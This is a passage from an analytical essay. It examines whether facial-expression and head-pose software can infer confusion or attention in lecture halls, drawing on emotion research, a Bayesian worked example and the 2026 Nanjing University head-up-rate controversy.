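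Much of the disagreement comes from the word "reliably". Witkower and colleagues mean that researchers who look for the association will find it. Durán and Fernández-Dols mean that the expression usually accompanies the emotion. An association can easily be reliable in the first sense but not the second. If two people are picked at random from studies with a correlation of .30, and both measures follow a normal distribution, the one with the stronger expression will have the stronger feeling about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Over a thousand pairs, that difference is too large to be luck, but for a single pair, guessing from the expression is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

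Witkower and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether emotions and faces go together. But a lecturer needs to know about one student, and the comparison with other effects in psychology doesn't help her. Those effects are mostly small ones that researchers detect by averaging over many people, so a measure can beat three quarters of them and still not be good enough to use on an individual. Adding more studies has hardly changed the estimate. A later version, with 76 studies and 4,487 people, gives a correlation of .31 and finds the predicted face in 22% of episodes.

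All these figures measure sensitivity. There is no pooled figure for specificity, because most of the studies did not report how often the face appeared without the emotion. That gap is serious for camera systems, which have to infer the feeling from the face. To infer a feeling from a scowl, a program has to allow for the other reasons people scowl and how common each one is.

### Posed and spontaneous faces

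The six faces are easy to recognise despite this loose link, partly because many of the best-known studies used poses. Ekman, for instance, asked Fore people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in various emotional stories. American students then watched videotapes of them and chose the emotion from six words. The students got 73 per cent right for happiness and 51 per cent for anger, but only 27 per cent for surprise and 18 per cent for fear, about what random guessing would give.

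More recent experiments have asked people in Canada and Gabon, and students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, to pose the faces they believe they make. The poses for anger, fear and surprise were fairly similar across these countries, while those for disgust and sadness differed more. Durán and Fernández-Dols found nearly the reverse in their pooled studies, which mostly recorded people's unplanned reactions, with disgust closest to its predicted face and surprise furthest from it. People know what a surprised face is supposed to look like, but they don't often make it when something surprises them.

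In one experiment, Achim Schützwohl and Rainer Reisenzein had people walk out of a laboratory into an unfamiliar room with green walls and a red office chair, where the corridor had been. Only 5 per cent showed the full surprised face, with wide eyes, raised brows and open mouth, and another 17 per cent showed the eyes and brows without the mouth. The participants thought they had looked much more surprised than they had. A student's later report that she must have looked completely lost is therefore weak evidence of what her face showed.

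Outside the laboratory, whether people smile seems to depend a good deal on whether they are interacting with others. Bowlers in one study rarely smiled at the pins after a good throw but often smiled when they turned to their friends. Crivelli, Fernández-Dols and a colleague looked for the Duchenne smile in winning judo fighters. This smile raises the cheeks and crinkles the eyes as well as lifting the lip corners, and many psychologists take it as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all while interacting with somebody, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Whether a winner was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

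Fernández-Dols also worked on the meta-analysis, and Crivelli champions the social-signal view, so other researchers' findings are a useful check. An earlier study of judo medallists by David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham did find the expected expressions. When Erika Rosenberg and Ekman had people watch emotional films and report their feelings moment by moment, their expressions closely matched their reports. Barrett and colleagues accept that such results exist but say that they do not replicate well. The film study also followed each person over time, a design that Witkower and colleagues wanted to see included, so some of the disagreement between studies may well come from how they were set up.

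### People alone at a screen

Unlike the bowlers and the judo fighters, a student watching a lecture has at most a distant audience. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, studied people in a situation closer to the student's. They used a hidden camera to film the faces of 358 people sitting alone at a computer, where some watched videos such as television commercials and others answered questions or tested faulty software. Afterwards the participants rated how strongly they had felt each of twelve emotions. A group of 1,383 students and Affdex, a commercial expression recognition program, then labelled the emotions in 232 of the face recordings.

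In 43 per cent of the videos, the students' label matched the emotion that the person had reported feeling most strongly. The program's label matched in 30 per cent. Happiness was the strongest reported emotion in 72 of the 144 videos that could count, so answering "happy" every time would have been right in 50 per cent, more often than either the students or the program. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students scored .19 and the program .07.

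Only seven people reported anger as their main emotion, and the program identified none of them. Only four reported disgust. Tcherkassof and Dupré also had to drop the 35 per cent of recordings in which a person gave two emotions the same top score. The experiment therefore can't be used to rank the emotions against one another. Display rules are an unlikely explanation for the low scores, because the participants were alone and didn't know about the camera, so they had no one to hide their feelings from.

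Fridlund could accept this result, since he would expect weak and uninformative faces when people have no one to signal to. He has also argued that people can signal to an imagined audience when they are alone. This makes his theory harder to refute, because almost any solitary smile could then count as support for it. Whether or not his theory is right, the result is discouraging for a system that films people who are mostly looking at a screen.

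### Actors, who want to be understood

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied 604 photographs by Howard Schatz, who had given 155 actors short written scenes to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley. Volunteers who read the scenes but did not see the photographs rated how far each scene evoked any of 13 emotions, and three certified FACS coders recorded the actors' facial movements.

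Actors playing angry scenes scowled about 30 per cent of the time. Half of all the scowls in the photographs came from scenes about something other than anger, though that share depends partly on how many angry scenes Schatz wrote. The match with the predicted face was moderate for fear, happiness, surprise and awe (though only two scenes counted as awe), and weak or worse for the other emotions. Intense scenes did not produce the typical faces any more often, and faces overlapped more between emotions in those scenes. Le Mau and colleagues suggest that intense scenes tend to involve several emotions at once.

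The study used actors, so it doesn't show what faces do in real anger. It is more relevant to the expressions people make when they want others to see an emotion, which should be the easiest to read. It also used still pictures, which lack the timing that may help people read a face, and the actors all worked in North America.

In a second part of the study, Le Mau and colleagues showed some volunteers the faces alone and others the faces together with the scenes. Ratings of the face and scene together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (typically .84) than with ratings of the face alone (.66). People who saw both relied mainly on the scene, though the face also influenced their ratings. A lecturer has this kind of context, such as knowing that she has just put up a difficult equation, but a program that works from cropped faces does not. In Northeastern University's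 *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*, Barrett says that companies claiming to detect anger really have "algorithms that can probably detect scowling".

### Six million videos

The strongest evidence that faces follow some worldwide pattern comes from Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. With colleagues at Google, they used software to check whether 16 kinds of expression appeared in the same sorts of situation across 6 million public videos from 144 countries. Expressions that people associate with awe were more common in videos of fireworks, those of amusement in practical jokes, and those of triumph at sporting events. About 70 per cent of these links were the same in any one region as in the rest of the world.

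*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a risk of circularity in linking facial expressions to situations. If the program that identified the situation could see the faces in the video, it might label something a party because people were smiling. For half of the videos, the researchers therefore identified the situation from the title and description alone, and they still found the link.

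In Yasmin Anwar's article for the University of California, Keltner says the study "supports Darwin's theory" that people everywhere express emotion in their faces. The study is strong evidence against the view that facial expressions are only local conventions. But the researchers didn't ask the people in the videos what they felt. They compared expressions with occasions, and a wedding guest may smile because she is happy or because the bride is looking at her. Ekman's and Fridlund's theories would both predict the regularity the study found. The software learned its 16 categories from untrained raters, who chose the labels that seemed right to them, so an "awe" expression is one that viewers tend to call awe. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also mapped what people take faces to mean, in six countries.

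### The largest test against reported feelings

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) later collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, accidents, pets and other subjects. After each video, the viewers chose from 34 emotions and rated how strongly they had felt them. Most took part in English, and 61 in Japanese. Human raters and a neural network described the faces, and the researchers tried to predict the reported feelings from those descriptions.

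A single recording predicted feelings poorly. From one American viewer's face, the researchers could predict what American viewers in general had felt about that video with a correlation of .26. In Japan, the correlation was .14. These figures are close to the .30 of the pooled studies, though they compare one person's face with other people's feelings. They are low partly because people react differently to the same video, and a viewer's own face did predict her own report better than a stranger's face did. The researchers could not say how well one face reveals one person's feelings, because they did not know how accurate the reports were.

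When researchers combined the faces of many viewers of the same video, the correlation with the viewers' average feeling rose to .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan. This is the best argument for lecture software that reports on the whole class rather than on individuals. Even if one face gives little information, two hundred may give a good deal, provided that the errors cancel out.

Those two figures can't safely be applied to a lecture hall. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, after people in pilot versions said they had been holding back, and students get no such instruction. The videos ranged from laughing babies to rotting carcasses, and people's reactions to those are much easier to tell apart by face than their reactions to a clear derivation and a muddled one. The model also learned from thousands of reported feelings, while a lecture system normally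 has none from its own students. Errors in the same direction also don't cancel out. A model trained on American faces predicted almost nothing when the researchers tested it on Japanese faces (.01), and it worked only after they adjusted for how strongly each group tends to move its face.

Cowen and several co-authors work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software, so they might have wanted to find that a single face reveals more about emotion. Yet they write that their findings do not support the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of a person's emotional state. They reject Barrett's theory but agree with her on this point.

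### Confusion, boredom and interest

Nearly all of this research is about Ekman's six emotions, but a lecturer wants to know who is confused, bored or interested. Barrett and colleagues covered only the six because there were too few studies of spontaneous faces in other states to support any conclusion. Tcherkassof and Dupré asked their participants about boredom and curiosity, and offered both labels to the people who watched the videos, but their analysis compared only the six. The study of actors included interest among its 13 emotions, with 63 scenes, and the actors' faces matched the predicted expression weakly at best.

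The most encouraging result comes from Cowen and colleagues, who found at least 12 kinds of experience, including boredom, confusion and interest, that faces could tell apart when averaged over many viewers. That makes it plausible that a hall of bored students looks different from a hall of interested ones. For a single student, though, a lowered brow is a poor guide to feeling. Barrett and colleagues note that people scowl when they are confused or concentrating as well as when they are angry. A lecturer would want to stop and explain to a confused student but keep quiet for one who is concentrating.

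## What can be inferred from a frown in a lecture hall?

A lecturer who sees a frown, in person or on a dashboard, wants to know how likely the student is to be confused. This is a reverse inference, and it depends only partly on how often confused students frown. Similarly, very few people with a rash have measles, even though most people with measles have a rash.

A frown here means a lowered brow, action unit 4. (Barrett and colleagues call that a scowl and use "frown" for the face people expect in sadness.)

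### Turning the probability round

In symbols, sensitivity is P(frown | confused), the probability that a student frowns given that she is confused. The lecturer needs P(confused | frown), the probability that a student is confused given that she is frowning. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(confused | frown) = P(frown | confused) × P(confused) ÷ P(frown)

In words, take the share of confused students who frown, multiply it by the share of all students who are confused, and divide by the share of all students who are frowning for any reason. That last share covers two groups:

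P(frown) = P(frown | confused) × P(confused) + P(frown | not confused) × P(not confused)

Calculating how likely a frowning student is to be confused requires two numbers besides the sensitivity: the base rate, P(confused), which is the proportion of students in the room who are confused, and how often students frown when they are not confused, which is 1 minus the specificity.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20 of the 200 students in a lecture are confused. Half of the confused students (10) frown. A fifth of the others (36) also frown, because they are concentrating, squinting at the screen or tired. Of the 46 students frowning, 10 are confused, or about 22 per cent. Software that reported every frown as confusion would be wrong about the other 36.

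A frown is still some evidence of confusion. A student picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being confused, and a frowning student has more than twice that chance. But the other 10 confused students are among the 154 who are not frowning, and a lecturer who relied on frowns would miss them.

Changing one number at a time shows what the answer depends on:

| Change to the example | Confused and frowning | Not confused but frowning | Chance that a frowning student is confused |
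|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 36 | 22% |
| Every confused student frowns | 20 | 36 | 36% |
| A tenth of the others frown | 10 | 18 | 36% |
| A twentieth of the others frown | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 60 students are confused | 30 | 28 | 52% |
| 4 students are confused | 2 | 39 | 5% |

Perfect sensitivity would still leave the 36 students who frown without being confused. Improving specificity helps more, because it affects the nine in ten students who are not confused. The base rate, or the share of students who are confused, matters as much as specificity, but designers cannot control it. It rises when the lecturer skips a step and falls when she tells an anecdote. The lower it is, the higher the specificity has to be. If only 4 students were confused, a frown would be as likely as not to indicate confusion only if no more than 2 of the other 196 were frowning, which is hard to imagine in a lecture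 hall.

The assumption that half of confused students frown is also generous. The pooled studies find the predicted face in only about a fifth of episodes of the six basic emotions. If only a fifth of confused students frowned, they would frown as often as everyone else, and the chance that a frowning student was confused would drop to 10 per cent, the same as for anyone in the room.

Most experiments would still count the frown in the example as a success. Barrett and colleagues point out that such experiments test whether a facial expression appears more often than it would by chance, and the confused students frown two and a half times as often as the rest.

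### What students feel while they study

Most of the states in ordinary expression recognition have a low base rate. *A Selective Meta-Analysis on the Relative Incidence of Discrete Affective States* (D'Mello, 2013) combined 24 studies of how often 14 states occurred among 1,740 learners in five countries, from middle-school pupils to adults, who were working with tutoring programs, games and simulations. It compared each state with the others on a standardised scale, where 0 means about as common as the rest.

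Engagement was consistently common, with a value of 2.5. Boredom (0.19), confusion (0.12), curiosity (−0.10) and happiness (−0.13) were near the middle, but varied a good deal between studies. Anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise, contempt, anxiety and delight were consistently rare, with values from −0.78 to −6.5.

Of the six basic emotions, only happiness occurs about as often as confusion or boredom. Five of the seven labels in Sharma and colleagues' concentration index name states that learners seldom have. A classifier that is very good at telling a posed angry face from a posed sad one can still fail in a lecture hall. If one of the 46 frowning students is angry, a program that has no label for confusion or concentration and calls them all angry is right about only that student.

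None of this comes from lectures, and the base rates may not apply to them. D'Mello found that the variation between studies depended more on who judged the emotion (the learners or an observer) and where the study took place (a classroom or a laboratory) than on the kind of technology.

Published figures for how often confusion occurs differ widely. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, a handbook chapter that draws on their own research, report that confusion made up a third of the emotions coders recorded in 50 hours of teaching by expert human tutors. Zhao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark*, filmed Chinese university students in ordinary lessons, libraries, laboratories and dormitories, and confusion accounted for 1.40 per cent of their 2,649 clips. About five people judged each clip, choosing from five categories, and the other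 four were neutrality (65 per cent), distraction (20), fatigue (7) and enjoyment (6).

The two figures measure slightly different things. A good tutor keeps students at the edge of what they understand, so tutoring should produce more confusion than reading in a library. The people who judged the clips could count only visible confusion, so 1.40 per cent is probably too low. Still, the choice of figure makes a large difference in the example: a frowning student has a 56 per cent chance of being confused if a third of the students are, but only about a 3 per cent chance if 1.40 per cent are.

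### One brow, several states

Charles Darwin wrote in 1872 that a man deep in thought frowns only when he meets some obstacle. If he was right, a frown would distinguish a student who is stuck from one who is following comfortably.

Two small studies of people using the tutoring program AutoTutor support him. In the first, as D'Mello and Graesser describe, seven learners said aloud what they were feeling as they worked, and the researchers coded their faces with FACS. Confusion was associated with a lowered brow, with tightened eyelids (action unit 7), and with the two together. It was also more weakly associated with raised lip corners, the main movement in a smile. In the second study, 28 learners used the program for 32 minutes, and two trained judges later rated their emotions from the videos. The brow and eyelid movements again predicted confusion, but the raised lip corners did not.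 Using the same coding, the researchers found movements that distinguished frustration from a neutral face, but none that distinguished boredom from one.

The result for the brow has held up twice, though on 35 people, each alone with a computer. It concerns how often confused people frown, P(frown | confused), and doesn't show how often students in a lecture hall frown for other reasons, most obviously concentration. Paul Rozin and Adam Cohen, who studied Americans' everyday facial expressions, reported in 2003 that expressions of confusion, concentration and worry were all common. Darwin's rule does not help much in telling confusion from hard concentration, because he also saw frowns in effortful deliberation, and a student successfully working through a proof meets small obstacles all the time.

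If a bored face looks neutral, it looks like the face of a student who is listening contentedly, and the software has no facial movement from which to infer boredom. A program that still outputs "bored" must be relying on something else, such as posture or the way its training clips happened to look.

Confusion and frustration can be hard to separate even without a camera. *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?* describes researchers who merged the two into a single state, "confrustion", and newer evidence that they tend to occur together. However, *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026) found some evidence that faces differ between the two. It examined drivers' faces when a car's systems did something unexpected but harmless. The faces differed significantly between events meant to cause confusion and events meant to cause frustration, although the researchers'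 check on the events had found only small differences between the two feelings. Faces may therefore contain more information than the usual comparison with a few labels shows. But a significant difference between groups of faces is a poor guide to how often a program would misread a single face, and the faces may have been responding to the event rather than the feeling.

*Facial-R1* (2025) presents a model that explains its readings in terms of action units. In one example, the model describes raised brows with a slight furrow and interprets the furrow as "hinting at focus or puzzlement". A lowered brow can't support a much more specific inference than that.

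Test collections can hide the overlap between confused and unconfused faces. *ConfusionBench* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from DAiSEE, a public set of webcam clips of people learning online, and cut it into two-second pieces. Two AI models picked out the clips likely to show confusion. Two researchers then narrowed these down using a list of signs, headed by a lowered brow and tightened eyelids, that in most cases excluded anyone smiling. Two experts confirmed 224 of the remaining clips as confused. Nearly all of the 226 "not confused" clips collected for comparison came from footage showing none of the listed signs. As a result, the "not confused" clips will include hardly any students who lower their brows in concentration, and the confused clips will include hardly any who smile when they are lost.

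Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 80 per cent of these clips correctly, but the selection had already removed most of the faces that a lecturer would find hard to read. On ten five-minute recordings, the same model reported 201 episodes of confusion, compared with 101 in the labels, and only 38 per cent of its reports matched a labelled episode even loosely. Some of the excess came from splitting one episode into several. The figures for one recording imply that the labels treat the student as confused throughout, while Gemini reported 22 separate episodes. Dong and colleagues also found that the model tended to count ambiguous moments, such as a hand on the chin, as confusion.

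### Confused does not mean failing

Even when the software correctly identifies a student as confused, the lecturer still has to decide whether that is bad news. D'Mello and Graesser think it often isn't. In their account, confusion arises when something new clashes with what a person already believes, and the effort of resolving the clash produces learning. They cite a study of physics tutoring by Kurt VanLehn and colleagues, in which students rarely learned a concept unless they had first got stuck, whatever the tutor explained. In another study, observers noted the emotions of 34 AutoTutor users every five minutes, and confusion was the only emotion that predicted how much they learned.

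Correlations like these could arise just because harder material both confuses people and teaches them more. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014) therefore caused confusion deliberately. Learners discussed the merits of research studies, many of them flawed, with an animated tutor and an animated fellow student. In the control trials, the characters made no false statements and did not contradict each other. In the other trials, they disagreed, with one or both of them wrong, and asked the learner to decide who was right. The program corrected every false statement before the conversation ended.

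The contradictions confused learners, who were somewhat reluctant to admit it, but their answers to questions asked immediately afterwards showed it more clearly. Learners learned more than in the control trials only when a contradiction had confused them, and then the gain was substantial. It appeared on multiple-choice tests and on a harder task, finding flaws in studies quite unlike the ones they had discussed. In a related experiment, the program told learners that their correct answers were wrong. They reported more confusion, took longer to respond and spent longer on an explanatory text, but again learned more only if they said the feedback had confused them.

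The researchers controlled when Dr. Williams and Chris contradicted each other, but they couldn't control whether a learner became confused. A learner who got confused may have been paying enough attention in that trial to notice the disagreement, and the attention could explain the learning. D'Mello and Graesser partly accept this, since they credit the thinking that goes with confusion and not the feeling. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because each learner worked in a laboratory, had to answer, and was eventually corrected. A student in a lecture may get none of these, because the lecturer moves on to the next slide whether or not the student has understood the last one. D'Mello and Graesser say it is unclear whether their findings hold in classrooms, and they advise against deliberately confusing students who are struggling, poorly motivated or close to dropping out.

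*Examining the Relationship Between Confusion and Learning*, a student thesis (McWeeney, Wong and Mills, 2021), combined nine papers with 11 groups of learners and found no overall relationship between confusion and learning (the estimate was 0.084, which could easily be due to chance). The individual correlations ran from −0.27 to 0.55. This spread would be expected if some confusion helps learning and some harms it, and a simple correlation adds the two together.

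Whether confusion helps learning seems to depend on whether it ends. D'Mello and Graesser describe an experiment in which people studied how devices such as toasters and doorbells work and then tried to diagnose a fault. Afterwards they watched videos of their own faces and rated their confusion continuously. For some participants, confusion rose, held for a while and then faded. For others, it crept upwards and never faded. The first group did significantly better on a later comprehension test. D'Mello and Graesser propose that a learner who stays stuck for long enough becomes frustrated, then bored, and gives up. They have not yet measured how long each stage takes.

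A frown ten seconds after a difficult slide and a frown five minutes after it call for different responses, even if both students are confused and both are labeled "confused".

### The slide, the last minute and the neighbour's joke

A lecturer has context for a frown, such as the slide on the screen, what she said a minute ago or a joke from the back row. Emotion researchers define context more broadly. Barrett and colleagues include who else is present, what has just happened, how the person slept, whether he is hungry and the customs of his culture. In *Emotional Learning Analytics*, D'Mello and Jensen make the same point about anxiety, which looks different before a speech than before a test, and different a day ahead than a minute ahead.

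Context can change both the base rate and the specificity in Bayes' theorem. Suppose that the lecturer puts up a hard derivation and 80 of the 200 students are now confused. If half of them frown, and a fifth of the other 120 still do, 40 of the 64 frowning students are confused, or about 63 per cent. That is much higher than 22 per cent because the derivation has confused more students, and the lecturer could have put the chance at 40 per cent before looking at any faces. A hard derivation also makes people concentrate. If two fifths of the students who are following it frown, they add 48 frowns instead of 24, and the chance that a frowning student is confused falls to 40 in 88, or 45 per cent, which is only slightly above the 40 per cent she could have estimated from the slide alone.

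Zhao and colleagues note that a happy expression may mean that a student is enjoying the lesson or that something unrelated has amused him. If a program had data showing that a neighbour had just told him a joke, it could give the smile less weight as a sign that he was enjoying the lesson.

One experiment directly tested whether adding the surroundings to the input helps. The model takes 16 frames from each clip in two versions, one cropped to the face and one showing the whole scene, and compares them with a written description of each category. With faces alone, it recognised 61.19 per cent of the clips, averaged over the five categories so that rare ones count equally. With the whole frame alone, the score was about three points lower because the face takes up so little of the picture. With both, it was 68.00 per cent. Almost all of the benefit that the researchers stress is in recognising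 distraction, where the score rose from 51.43 to 70.48 per cent. In one clip, a student's face alone suggests that she is studying, but the wider view shows her using her phone.

That is a real improvement, and for phones the inference probably improves too, since a phone in the hand is good evidence of distraction. But the people who labelled the clips also saw the whole scene, so some of the gain may only be closer agreement with them. The experiment shows very little about confusion. Using the whole frame alone made the model worse at recognising it. The set has only about 37 clips of confusion, about seven of them in the fifth that the researchers kept for testing. When they tried the model on primary-school pupils, it recognised no confusion, though only 4 of those 468 clips showed any.

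A wide shot of a student's desk can show a phone or a book, but not whether the last slide made sense. Tutoring programs had that kind of context because they recorded what each student did, which lecture software usually doesn't. D'Mello and Graesser looked at the 15 seconds before each episode of confusion with AutoTutor. Confusion tended to come early in the session, after vague hints or negative feedback, and with slow, short and poor answers. D'Mello and Jensen describe detectors for a physics game that school pupils played in class. The detectors that used faces were more accurate than those that used the record of each pupil's actions in the game, but they could give a reading in only 65 per cent of cases. Combining the two raised that to 98 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy.

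Some designers have begun to combine faces with other information from the lecture. *A Cross-Cultural Confusion Model for Detecting and Evaluating Students' Confusion* (2024) describes a detector for large classes that processed more than a million face images from 15 classroom videos and is meant to alert the instructor. It also has a component that retrieves material from audio for a language model to use. If the audio includes the lecturer's voice, a system like this could show her what she was saying when students frowned, and she could judge whether the passage was hard. Zhao and colleagues started with the faces and added the scene. To find out whether the faces add anything, a researcher would have to start by predicting confusion from the slide and the minute before it, then add the faces and measure how much the prediction improved.

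## Does a raised head mean that a student is paying attention?

Software that reports a head-up rate infers attention from the position of students' heads without estimating their emotions, so it avoids the problem of interpreting frowns. Goldberg, Sümer and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive or Not?*, describe attention as a filter that determines how much information, and which information, enters working memory, where people hold what they are thinking about. Students can attend to a lecture while bored or miss it while cheerful. The weak link between facial expressions and emotions is therefore not evidence against the head-up rate, but the inference from posture to attention needs its own test.

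### From a picture to a head-up rate

Head pose consists of three angles: yaw (how far the head turns left or right), pitch (how far it tips up or down) and roll (how far it leans towards a shoulder). A head-up rate depends mainly on pitch.

One way to estimate the angles of a head starts with landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A program rotates a three-dimensional model of an average face until its landmarks match those in the picture as closely as possible. This method needs a clear view of the face. For *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) filmed lessons at a German secondary school, with the pupils two to ten metres from the cameras. OpenFace, a program that relies on landmarks, could process only about 30 to 40 per cent of the face data with high confidence. The researchers instead trained a neural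 network on faces with known angles, so that it could estimate head pose without precise landmarks. On a standard set of test pictures, its estimates were wrong by 7.36 degrees on average.

Gaze is harder to estimate than head direction, because the eyes turn independently of the head. On a back-row face 19 pixels wide, each eye covers only about four pixels. Software for a large hall has to infer gaze from head direction, so it cannot tell whether a student is watching the lecturer or the clock above the lecturer.

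The designer also has to decide how far a head can drop before it counts as down. This is complicated because the software measures the head's angle relative to the camera, not the lecturer. If the camera hangs 1.8 metres above the students' eye level, a student 4 metres away who looks straight ahead appears to have her head tipped down 24 degrees, while a student 15 metres away in the same posture appears to have hers tipped down 7 degrees. With a cut-off of 20 degrees, the software would count the near student as looking down and the far one as looking up, unless it corrected for where each student sat.

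The rate itself is a simple fraction:

head-up rate = heads above the cut-off ÷ heads detected

Like the average engagement score, the rate leaves out anyone the software fails to detect. The software may miss a student bent over a notebook because the camera captures mostly hair. If 12 of 20 students look up and the software misses 4 of the 8 who don't, the rate is 75 per cent instead of 60. *PriorNet* (Vedernikov, 2026) replaces missing faces in engagement videos with blank frames and lets the network learn whether the gaps are informative. It does not assume that a missing face means a disengaged person, because the person may be badly lit.

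Software can detect posture fairly well. According to Sümer and colleagues, a system by Fujii and others classified heads as up or down with an average accuracy of 89.8 per cent on 30 minutes of video of five students. But Goldberg and colleagues report that Fujii's team did not check the system against any test or observation of learning, and reported only the experiences of three teachers who used it.

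### Four students

A raised head doesn't reliably show that a student is paying attention. Students who are taking notes or reading the textbook may be paying attention with their heads down, while a student looking at the lecturer may be planning dinner. Another may have looked up because the lecturer asked her to.

| Student | Head | Counted as attentive? | Attending to the lecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
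| Takes notes | Down | No | Yes |
| Reads the textbook | Down | No | Yes, if it is the passage under discussion |
| Stares and plans dinner | Up | Yes | No |
| Looks up on request | Up | Yes | Unknown |

Two of the four students have their heads up, so the head-up rate is 50 per cent. As a measure of attention, it misclassifies the note-taker, who is looking down but following the lecture, and the student planning dinner, who is looking up but not listening. Whether it classifies the other two correctly depends on things the camera does not record. If the lecturer asks everyone to look up, the rate rises to 100 per cent, although the student planning dinner is still not listening and the note-taker has lost the end of the sentence she was writing.

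The head-up rate may also fall because students are paying attention. When a lecturer writes out a proof for students to copy, those who are following look down every few seconds. Averaging over a large class doesn't remove this error, since everyone is copying the same proof.

Still, posture and attention are probably linked to some extent. People tend to look towards what they want to take in, and looking towards it helps them process it. Students also lower their heads to use a phone hidden under the desk. If the share of raised heads falls from 90 to 30 per cent in twenty minutes, a lecturer who has not asked for any writing has reason to wonder why.

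### Nanjing University, November 2026

A dispute at Nanjing University made the head-up rate a national issue in China. In the summer of 2026, the university refitted 113 public classrooms on its Xianlin campus under a contract worth a little over 31.5 million yuan (about 4.7 million US dollars). *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (The Paper, 2026) reported that the tender's technical requirements included face detection, face recognition, automated head counts and calculation of the head-up rate.

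In *南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说* (2026), 时代周报 (Time Weekly) counted eight uses of the word "face" in those requirements and three of "head-up rate". The purchase list included 115 media units with built-in algorithms for both, at 7,000 yuan each. Together they cost 805,000 yuan, about 2.6 per cent of the contract, though other items on the list could also detect or recognise faces. The university said the project was for better audio and video, live streaming between campuses and recordings for students to replay, and most of the money may well have gone on those.

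Students first received a notice that the new system would record attendance in certain courses for a week. A screenshot showing a lecture hall above a row of statistics then spread online. China Digital Times lists the figures as 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75 per cent and a head-up rate of 92.63 per cent. The Paper reported that a teacher had told a class chat group that attendance data would directly affect coursework marks and might lead to exam results being cancelled. Some students complained that the university had not asked for their consent.

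A rate of 92.63 per cent means that 88 of the 95 students present had their heads raised. Because another 64 students were absent, those 88 were only 55 per cent of everyone expected. One more lowered head would have changed the rate by about a percentage point, so two decimal places imply more precision than a count of 95 people can give. The lateness figure is also odd, because if all 70 late students were among the 95 in the room, nearly three quarters of those present had arrived late.

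In the screenshot, the front rows are empty, most students sit towards the middle and back, and many have computers open. Someone who saw only the head-up rate would think the lecture was going very well. The screenshot does not show the cut-off angle, which determines whether a student reading email on a laptop counts as looking up.

The university replied in a statement on 4 November that, without authorisation, the system does not collect faces or other biometric data in teaching and does not perform face recognition. It denied that attendance would count towards marks. It said the pictures were a personal screenshot that somebody took in May while supervising teaching online at the Suzhou campus. It also said the system no longer counted the head-up rate, because ways of learning in class had become more varied.

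If the Suzhou explanation is right, the 92.63 per cent did not come from the refitted classrooms. But in that case, someone supervising classes at the university could already see a head-up rate in May. Wu Shuangjian (吴双建, 2026), a commentator for Jimu News, asked whether "no longer" meant that the system had been counting heads until then, and the statement does not settle this. Time Weekly objected that the equipment still has the functions, and that no document shows who controls whether they are turned on. The assurance about biometric data is also qualified by the words "without authorisation", and the university did not explain who could give authorisation.

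The university dropped the rate for much the same reason its critics had given. Shen Bin (沈彬, 2026), in *一流学府何必强求抬头率？*, wrote that a raised head need not mean listening and a lowered one need not mean distraction. He feared that students would sit up straight to please the software. Ye Kefei, a blogger translated by China Digital Times, contrasted a student bent over a textbook with one whose head is up while his mind wanders. The university was right to stop, but it could have foreseen the problem before inviting bids for software to calculate the rate, since students were already taking notes and reading textbooks.

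Other universities still use the measure. According to Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China's AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026), students at Jiangnan University and Southern Medical University say staff have told them head-up rates are becoming part of teachers' evaluations. A lecturer in southern China, who did not know what her university would do with the data, found herself repeatedly telling students, "Heads up, look at me."

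### Checking posture against something else

Testing whether posture reveals attention requires a measure of attention that isn't based on posture, which some studies lack. Sümer and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomas and Jayagopi, who filmed ten students watching motivational videos. Observers labelled engagement by whether a student was looking towards the screen, talking to a neighbour or gazing elsewhere. Software using head pose, gaze and facial movements reached an AUC of up to .83. AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a random engaged moment than to a random disengaged one, so .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the observers had largely defined engagement as looking at the screen, and the software predicted it from where students were looking. Sümer and colleagues object that a student can listen while looking away or taking notes.

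Students' own reports avoid that circularity. In the Lausanne study of head movements, Raca asked students roughly every ten minutes whether their attention was low, medium or high. A classifier that used each student's row, head movement and time spent still matched their answers 61.86 per cent of the time, and scored .30 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

Goldberg and colleagues filmed 52 university students in three statistics seminars, all with the same teacher, and analysed 30 to 45 minutes of each. Three trained raters watched each student and used a joystick to score visible engagement every second. The scale ran from −2, for disturbing others, to +2, for activities such as asking questions or explaining the material to a classmate. After the session, the students rated their own involvement, interest and cognitive engagement, and took a knowledge test.

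The human ratings correlated between .49 and .62 with the students' self-reports and .30 with their test scores. An attentive observer can therefore see something relevant to learning, although a correlation of .30 leaves most of the differences in test scores unexplained.

The researchers then trained software to reproduce the raters' scores, always testing it on a student whose data had not been used to train it. Classmates, laptops and water bottles hid so many faces that the researchers could use data from only 30 of the 52 students.

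| Cues the software used | Correlation with raters | Correlation with knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
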